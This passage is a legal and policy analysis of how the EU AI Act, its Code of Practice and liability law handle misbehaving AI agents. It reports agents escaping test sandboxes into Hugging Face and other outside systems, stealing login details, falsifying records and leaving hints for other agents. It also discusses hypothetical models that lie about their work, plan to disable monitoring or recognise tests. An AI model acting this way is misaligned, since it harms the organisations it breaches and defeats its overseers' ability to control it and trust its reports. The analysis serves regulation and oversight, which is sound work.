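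Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Article 2(8) gives his argument some support because it exempts activities, not models. Testing a model in a sandbox is exempt, but breaking into another company is hard to call research. Even without the exemption, the Act applies only if the model meets the conditions in Article 2(1).

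Timing is also a problem, because the safety duties are mostly about preparation, such as evaluating a model and reducing its risks. If those duties began only when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, OpenAI could hardly have breached them by preparing badly in June. To hold OpenAI responsible for what it did in June, the Commission would have to enforce the Act in the testing phase, which the official said it wouldn't do.

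Scannell disagrees and told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, which they say leaves Europeans "unprotected". Their argument is stronger for a model that a company has never released. But Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so their description is too broad for a model already on sale.

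### The released model and the unreleased one

GPT-5.6 Sol may have been on sale when it took part in the break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July and describes a launch "around the world", after an earlier preview for a small group of partners. The tests had begun by 8 July, and the break-in started on 11 July. If the launch included the EU, the exemption in Article 2(8) could have covered the start of the tests but not the break-in.

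The model OpenAI was testing ran without its usual safeguards, but those safeguards surround the model, and removing them doesn't turn it into a different model that has yet to reach the market. OpenAI might object that customers never received the version without safeguards, and there is good evidence that customers face a much lower risk. In later experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

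Sol played the smaller part, which is a difficulty for the Commission because OpenAI could argue that Sol would have done little harm alone. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. Some of Sol's actions also relied on discoveries other agents had shared.

However, the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. An assessment of Sol should therefore have covered what Sol might do alongside a more aggressive model. The Commission could then ask about the research model without having to show that the Act covers it directly.

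The research model is probably outside the Act. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the model, for internal research, so it may qualify for the permanent exemption in Article 2(6). To apply the Act to it, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI put the model into service in the EU, or that it came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale there. In the second case, the Commission might treat the two as one model under its lifecycle reading.

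That possibility also matters for another internal model, which gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI says it belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but stresses that it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Under the lifecycle reading, different post-training may not be enough to make it a different model.

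Anthropic's cases differ because the company ran the tests as part of its normal checks before release. The exemption in Article 2(8) would have covered Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 at that stage, but both later became production models.

| Model | Status during the incident | Do the safety duties for models apply? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On the market, if the July launch included the EU | Yes |
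| OpenAI's internal research model | Not intended for release | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | In testing before release | Under the lifecycle reading, yes, once on the EU market |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Internal | Probably not |

This result is hard to defend as policy, because the Act most clearly covers Sol even though OpenAI's research model did more damage to Hugging Face.

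### Should the exemption change?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its reading of the exemption as soon as possible. He told MLex that judging each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption covers models that escape from tests, he thinks the Act needs an update, because the risk begins once the technology exists, even before the public can use it.

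Benifei and his three colleagues link the gap to the EU's decision to shelve its planned AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers accountable for harm. Reviving those rules could help a company like Hugging Face get compensation. But it wouldn't require a developer to assess an unreleased model for loss of control, so it would leave Article 2(8) unchanged.

Legislators could instead end the exemption whenever a system under test reaches outsiders' systems. This would write the Commission's current position into the law and answer Scannell's objection. But it would have the same timing problem unless the law also specified what the company should have done beforehand.

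A duty to contain dangerous models during tests would deal with that problem. It could apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt university groups studying small models. Under such a duty, OpenAI would have had to secure its sandbox whether or not it planned to sell the research model, and Anthropic would have had to check that the internet connection was closed.

The main argument against such a duty is that companies might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, which are a safety measure, if each test carried legal risk. Limiting the duty to containment would make this less likely, because a company could still test whatever it liked inside a secure environment. It would be harder to justify applying EU law to a test in California by a company that sells nothing in Europe. Legislators could restrict the duty to companies that already have a model on the EU market.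 This would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not a new developer whose first model escaped before the company had sold anything.

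## Must a developer report a model's misbehaviour?

A developer must report misbehaviour only if it has led to one of the harms listed in the Act or, under the Code of Practice, to a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that catches its model scheming before any such harm or breach occurs doesn't have to report it as an incident. Even when a model has reached outsiders' systems, as happened several times in 2026, it can be unclear whether the duty applies.

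### Two duties

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. This duty took effect in August 2025, before OpenAI's agents started to cause trouble in May 2026, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until August 2026.

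Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. The provider also has to investigate, and until it has told the authority, it can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause, a restriction that Article 55 doesn't contain. This restriction would matter for the recruitment agent that learned to mark down career breaks, because retraining it could destroy the evidence of what it had learned.

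Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the first systems become legally high-risk. After that, one event could trigger both duties. If the recruitment agent broke discrimination law, the software company that sells it would report to a national authority under Article 73, and the developer of the model inside it might have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* points out that the draft guidance doesn't deal with Article 55. The guidance would therefore help only the software company.

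### What makes an incident serious

Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes in a commentary on the draft guidance. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
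- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition includes the word "incident", so it also covers misbehaviour that isn't clearly a malfunction, such as an agent stealing a password to finish its task.

The word "indirectly" covers harm that passes through a human decision. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI assistant whether two medicines are safe together. The assistant claims to have checked, though it hasn't, and a patient who takes both needs intensive care. The false claim led to the harm through the pharmacist's decision.

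The limits are less clear for the other harms. A disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible, so an agent that shut down a power station for an afternoon might not meet that condition. But an infringement of fundamental rights law doesn't have to be serious. If an agent copied a database of customers' names and addresses, the developer might have to report it because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. The developer could reply that the company holding the database was responsible for keeping it secure. But if the copy ended up on the developer's servers, the developer might itself have broken data protection law.

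Harm to property is the category that matters most when a model breaks into a company's systems, but the Act doesn't define property. If an agent only copies files, the owner still has them but must pay for an investigation. Deleting records does more obvious damage, but the EU's Product Liability Directive lists the destruction of data separately from damage to property. A developer could use that to argue that data isn't property in EU law. The AI Act serves a different purpose, though, and an authority could reasonably count a large repair bill as harm to property. DLA Piper reports that companies have criticised the definition of a serious incident for its vague terms.

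### Scheming that harms nobody

Suppose a developer reads its model's reasoning during a test, finds a plan to switch off the monitoring software once customers start using the model, and stops the test. The plan may be the most important thing anyone has learned about the model, but it isn't a serious incident because it hasn't led to any of the listed harms.

The AI Office might still find out from the Model Report if the developer has signed the Code. But the developer doesn't have to send an update about a changed risk assessment within days.

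The definition is also weak for cases like this one because it refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, whereas Article 55(1)(c) puts the duty on providers of models. The mismatch seldom matters for agents, which are normally systems too. It matters more if a thief copies a model's weights from a server. The thief can then run the model without safeguards, but no system has malfunctioned and nobody has been harmed yet.

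Recital 115 calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", so the drafters evidently meant developers to report such incidents even when the fault lies in the model. The word "development" also suggests that harm during a test can count. But the recital isn't binding, and it doesn't cover misbehaviour that causes no serious incident.

### Deadlines in the Code

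Article 55(1)(c) requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice specifies the number of days. The Code also adds serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. Most of its other deadlines match those in Article 73, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises.

| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73, binding) | Models with systemic risk (Code, voluntary) |
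|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |

These are the maximum periods for a first report. Under the Code, the company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm.

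The category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside location. This is the most important addition for model misbehaviour, because a signatory has to report such a breach without first working out whether it seriously harmed anyone's property.

The Code's reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Anthropic, for example, found out in the summer of 2026 that one of its models had entered outside systems in January. If a company never searched its records, the period might never begin. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in media reports and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them.

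### What the report has to contain

The Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list of relevant information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Under the Code, a company has to describe:

- when the incident began and ended;
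- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role;
- the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do;
- the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed;
- any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

When a model misbehaves, the root cause is the hardest part to explain. The company whose assistant claimed to have checked two medicines would have to find out why the assistant made that claim. Training might have rewarded confident answers, or a tool might have failed without the assistant detecting it. If the company doesn't know the cause yet, it can say so and complete the report later.

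The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This should make companies less reluctant to file one, though a detailed account of failed safeguards could still be used against them if a victim sues.

Neither reporting duty requires a developer to tell the victim or the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose its model's break-ins to the public. Faster reports to the AI Office wouldn't necessarily have helped the organisations whose systems the agents had entered.

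### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

At the end of July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly a day after connecting it with its own tests, so it told the Commission well within the Code's five-day deadline.

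It is less clear that the Act required this. Fischer and Presta write that the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the break-in, because nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure was disrupted, no fundamental rights were infringed and no property was seriously harmed. They add that the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

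Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Their first conclusion is convincing in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI has signed the Code and agents that gain administrator-level access to another company's systems have surely caused a serious cybersecurity breach. Without the Code, the Commission would have to argue that Hugging Face's repair costs amounted to serious harm to property, or that the agents had infringed fundamental rights law.

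A later incident could fall outside the reporting duty in several ways. The developer might not have signed the Code and might reject the Commission's guidelines. The model might be unreleased, like OpenAI's research model, in which case Article 55 might not apply. Or the agents might enter a system, look around and leave without taking or changing anything, which would make the breach harder to call serious.

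### RubyGems and the German wiki

Two earlier events show how difficult borderline cases are. In May 2026, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby, noticed apparently malicious activity. They stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*.

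Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that in September independent researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents and claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they did so for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws.

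A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply with the Act, but doesn't quote the spokesperson saying so, and concedes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

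Whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends largely on whose account is right. If the agents only collected public information, OpenAI had nothing to report, but if they uploaded malicious files and forced the maintainers to close registrations, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. The researchers published their findings on 11 September. If OpenAI had accepted them that day, its five days to report would have run out on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article.

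The other event involved DseWiki, a German website that programmers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site to store results and leave hints for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and that some of the agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

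News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported this incident to the Commission. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it hadn't, but the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received a report. Both ABC Color and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quote Regnier, whose confirmation is better evidence because it comes directly from the Commission. He wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it came without undue delay. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly on 5 September, after Reuters had found that its leadership had known about it weeks earlier.

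OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident. The Next Web notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm. If that's right, OpenAI reported an apparently harmless incident but did not report the one in which a registry had to close to new users for four days. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets its duty narrowly. Its report on the wiki is evidence against this, unless OpenAI filed it mainly because the story was already public.

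The wiki also shows a problem with judging each action separately. One edit by one agent does no harm, but thousands of agents sharing ways around their restrictions could be dangerous. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one failure. Its example is pricing programs at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any agreement. The definition in Article 3(49) doesn't prevent an authority from adding up the effects of many agents, but the agents must still have led to one of the listed harms.

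### Five events

The table shows how these rules apply to a developer that has signed the Code and has a systemic-risk model on sale in the EU.

| Event | Must the developer report it as a serious incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers catch the model lying about its work | Not reportable | The lie hasn't led to any listed harm, though the developer may have to update its Model Report |
| The model escapes from its sandbox, but a firewall stops it before it reaches the internet | Not reportable | This is a near miss, and nobody outside the company is affected |
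| The model enters another company's system | Arguable | A serious breach is reportable under the Code within five days, but a brief look at an unprotected server may not be serious |
| The model steals login details | Arguable | The theft may infringe data protection law or be a serious breach, especially if the model uses the details, but one unused test password is probably too minor |
| A person dies because of the model's false report | Reportable | Death is on the list, even if a human decision came between the report and the death |

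For a developer that hasn't signed the Code, the break-in and the theft would be harder to classify, because the Commission would have to rely on Article 3(49) and its own guidelines. If the model had never been released, the developer might not have to report even the death under Article 55.

### Should developers report near misses?

The best argument for reporting near misses is that authorities learn about a danger in time to act on it. In aviation, EU law already requires pilots and airlines to report events that could have caused an accident, such as two planes coming too close, so a confusing runway layout can be discovered before it causes a crash. Similarly, reporting the escape that the firewall stopped could help other developers find a weakness in their own sandboxes.

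Discussing American state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that a law requiring reports only after massive damage adds little, because a government will hear about a disaster anyway. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how dangerous it has become, without the details a report would provide. Arnold and Llerena think developers should have to report loss of control and the theft of a model even if no harm follows.

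The state laws in California, New York and Illinois go further than the EU's Act by already covering some deception that hasn't harmed anyone. Developers must report it if a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. So the developer that found a plan to switch off monitoring would have nothing to report if its testers had been trying to elicit such plans.

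Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in met all these conditions. When they wrote, it wasn't known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding that agents tried to falsify records makes deception more plausible, but the increased risk of catastrophe would still be hard to prove. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the American standard.

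For harm that has already happened, the EU's rules are much broader than the American state laws. One death is enough to make an incident reportable in the EU, while one of the American categories requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's template also includes a root cause analysis, whereas the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. California allows 15 days for most reports and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027.

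One objection to reporting near misses is that there could be far too many. The office model in the earlier example made false reports in 0.4% of its tests after retraining. If it did ten million tasks a day at the same rate, its developer would have to notify officials of 40,000 cases every day, and they might overlook a serious one. Deception is also hard to identify, so companies would disagree about what to count.

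Companies might also look less carefully for misbehaviour if every discovery meant more paperwork and attention from the authorities. Arnold and Llerena would counter this with minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by skipping the tests. They also suggest protecting companies' confidential information and letting companies report periodically and combine cases anonymously.

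These suggestions would work well for the office model. Its developer could report every three months how often the model gave false reports, in what kinds of task, and whether the rate was rising. An escape from a sandbox is rarer and more urgent, so the developer could send a short notice within days and the details later. The drafters could add both kinds of report to the next version of the Code, which already asks for data on near misses connected to a serious incident. Legislators would have to change the Act to bind companies that don't sign the Code, because Article 55(1)(c) requires reports only about serious incidents.

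## What can the authorities do, and what have they done so far?

The European Commission can demand information from a model's provider, test the model itself, have the model taken off the EU market and fine the provider. By early December 2026, it had used only the first of these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. The powers work much better on a model that is on sale in the EU than on one that a company keeps to itself.

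Only the Commission can enforce the model duties, which it does through the AI Office. *Article 88, EU AI Act* allows national authorities to ask the Commission to act. For example, if officials examining the recruitment agent suspected that the underlying model caused its fault, they could ask the Commission to investigate the model's developer.

### Demanding information and testing the model

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. A provider that refuses or sends misleading answers risks a fine.

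This power is mild but useful against misbehaviour, because most of the evidence is in the company's own logs. The Commission could ask the office model's developer for records of every test run in which the model hid what it had done. However, the Commission can only learn what the company knows, so if the model has fooled its developer, an honest reply will repeat the model's false account.

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model if it has insufficient information or wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand technical access to the model, including its source code. Suppose the developer of the office model claims that 0.4% of the model's reports are false. The AI Office gives the model 500 new tasks and finds 20 false reports (4%), when there should be about two at the developer's rate. The developer would have to explain the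 difference. A low rate of false reports would be less informative, because the model might have recognised the AI Office's tests too.

### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 contains the strongest measures. In the wording of 2024, as given in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU;
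- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be liable to a fine.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a company never tested its model for loss of control, the Commission could fine it for that. But the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model before requesting particular safeguards, and a model that behaved well in the evaluation might give it no grounds for concern. Oddly, the power to withdraw a model doesn't depend on an evaluation, only on the measure being "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect good evidence. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides,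 unless the matter is urgent.

A withdrawal works well if the model runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can cut off its EU customers almost immediately. If people have already downloaded the weights, the provider can stop distributing them but can't get the copies back. It also can't get back a copy that the model has made of itself on a stranger's computer.

Withdrawal only prevents people in the EU from using a model, so a model running in California could still attack a server in Lyon. It also has no effect on OpenAI's research model, which was never for sale.

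Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools, but that a provider can reply that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He thinks regulators should specify what safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes its safety problems.

A negotiated promise may be the best way to regulate unreleased models. Under Article 93(3), if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. For example, a company might promise to have outsiders check every sandbox before a hacking test, whether or not the model being tested has been released. The Commission might struggle to impose such a rule on models that are not on the market, but a company that wants to end an investigation could agree to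 it.

### Fines

Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. The 7% cap given in some press reports, which would be €1.4 billion for the same company, applies to prohibited practices, such as making the intimate deepfakes described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer could face the 7% cap if its own chatbot illegally manipulated people, but not for failing to assess loss of control.

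Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can hurt even a company that earns little in Europe. It could therefore put some pressure on a company over how it treats its unreleased models, provided the company has breached a duty under the Act.

The Commission also has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. As under the ban on manipulation, a company could argue that its tests were good but the model had recognised them and misled the company, unless the company had ignored signs of this.

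OpenAI might also have a defence based on timing. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Article 101 took effect on 2 August. EU law doesn't allow retroactive penalties, so the Commission may not be able to fine OpenAI for failures that had ended by then. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI was still using an inadequate risk assessment in August, or gave misleading answers afterwards.

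### How problems come to the Commission's attention

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office. Its members, listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code of Practice. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can then use any of its powers, but it doesn't have to act.

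An alert could be valuable against scheming because the panel can issue one before anyone is harmed. If a study found that a model on sale in the EU had tried to disable its monitoring software, the panel could issue an alert at once, while the developer might have no incident to report.

Employees can also warn the Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers, including contractors. An engineer who thought her company was ignoring evidence of deception by its model could use it even if the company had no duty to report. A company that builds products on someone else's model can also complain about the model's provider, but not anonymously.

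Members of the public have less access. They can use the general complaints tool for AI systems that the Office supervises, but not for the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The retired teacher could complain that the finance chatbot had manipulated her, if the Office supervises it, but she couldn't complain that its developer had failed to assess the model's systemic risks.

The Omnibus gave the Office sole charge of most systems built on their provider's own model. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must now report serious incidents directly to the Office, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. This should make misbehaviour easier to trace, because the same authority can compare complaints about a company's chatbot with the safety tests of its model.

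### The record from August to December 2026

By 21 September, seven weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. In early October, The New Indian Express put the total at more than 30. Most had little to do with misbehaviour. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said about 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data, and about ten had received questions on safety. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and some from China. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate the models.

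On 9 October, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss of control. She said the safety requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the other two were external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

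Euronews reported on the day of the Dublin speech that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. The Commission was asking questions but hadn't opened formal proceedings. According to Constantin's summary of the article, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. It asked them to report all the cases in which models had breached containment, whether these cases had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The AI Act's scientific panel had contributed some of the questions.

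Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO, she explained that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to report incidents. Even an honest company can report late, as Anthropic did with its January incident.

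The companies replied on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), an article on the French technology site KultureGeek that is the only source for that date. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. The article also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

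The same people told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that argument, it will have to address the Act's exemption for testing before release. Formal proceedings could lead to the first official decision on the question, which the companies could then challenge in court.

### Is the Commission doing enough?

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and that Europeans can feel safe. As evidence, the Commission says companies have already had to hand over information, but Regnier declined to give The New Indian Express any details.

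Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, agrees that the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market but doubts that it has the means to use them. He wants the Commission to give the office political backing, independence and more technical staff.

The figures support him. In June, Virkkunen told the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The chairs of the Code's drafting had wanted 100 in that unit alone. The New Indian Express gave a total of around 125 for the Office in October. The difference may come from who counts as staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

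More staff wouldn't solve every problem. It took the EU months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing, following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but the company could reply that its own government had forbidden it to share the model. A delay of a few months matters because the provider may have released a more capable model by the time the Office finishes its tests.

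The official also said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. If companies expect the Commission to hesitate, the threat of a recall won't influence them much.

The Future Society, two other civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament have written an open letter on verifying companies' claims. Uuk reports that they also use it to ask for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. He calls the information requests a necessary first step, but not enough.

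It was reasonable for the Commission to begin with questions. It had held its powers for only four months, it didn't know how many incidents there had been, and a court would probably overturn a fine based on poor evidence. But it doesn't have to wait for satisfactory answers before testing a model. Article 92 allows an evaluation whenever the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, and a break-in involving a model on sale is a good reason for one. The letter's case for evaluations is therefore stronger than its case for immediate fines.

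Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt a company more than a single fine.

### Who pays for the damage?

Fines don't compensate victims, and the Act has no compensation scheme. Victims have to rely on other laws, many of which don't fit AI well.

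In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover harm caused by an AI system through someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

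That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Under one of its recitals, which fits model misbehaviour closely, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

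The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how these limits apply to cases like those discussed earlier, assuming the product was released after 9 December 2026.

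| Victim | Damage | Claim under the new directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who takes two medicines after an assistant falsely claims to have checked them | Injury | Probably |
| Retired teacher who loses €25,000 after a chatbot misleads her | Purely financial loss | No |
| Job applicants whom an agent marks down for career breaks | Discrimination | No |
| Company whose servers an agent breaks into | Investigation and repair costs | No, because the victim is a company |

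Even the patient's claim could be contested. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product because of a column that wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI provider could argue that its assistant's answer was also only information. The patient could reply that the assistant was software that failed to make a check it should have made, and that this is a fault in the product itself.

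The directive also gives manufacturers several defences. For example, a company isn't liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Victims of an escaped test model therefore face much the same difficulty as the Commission does under the AI Act.

A company can also argue that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was released. This argument is unlikely to help if an update under the company's control caused the misbehaviour. A model that learned a wrong goal in training had the defect from the start, even if nobody noticed until later.

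The defence best suited to scheming is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company might say that its model hid its aims from every known test. Its own ignorance wouldn't be enough, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available. The company would have to show that no existing method could have exposed the problem, which gets harder as researchers get better at detecting when a model knows it is being tested. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome of the same claim might depend on the country.

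Victims the directive doesn't cover have to rely on contract law or national liability law. Hugging Face, for example, would usually have to prove that OpenAI was at fault and that this caused its costs. Pandit told The New Indian Express that responsibility is even less clear after a model is sold, and that if it then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. The model's developer, the company that built the agent and the business using it could all blame one another. Hugging Face would have much better evidence than most victims, because OpenAI was running its own test and has published a detailed account of what went wrong.
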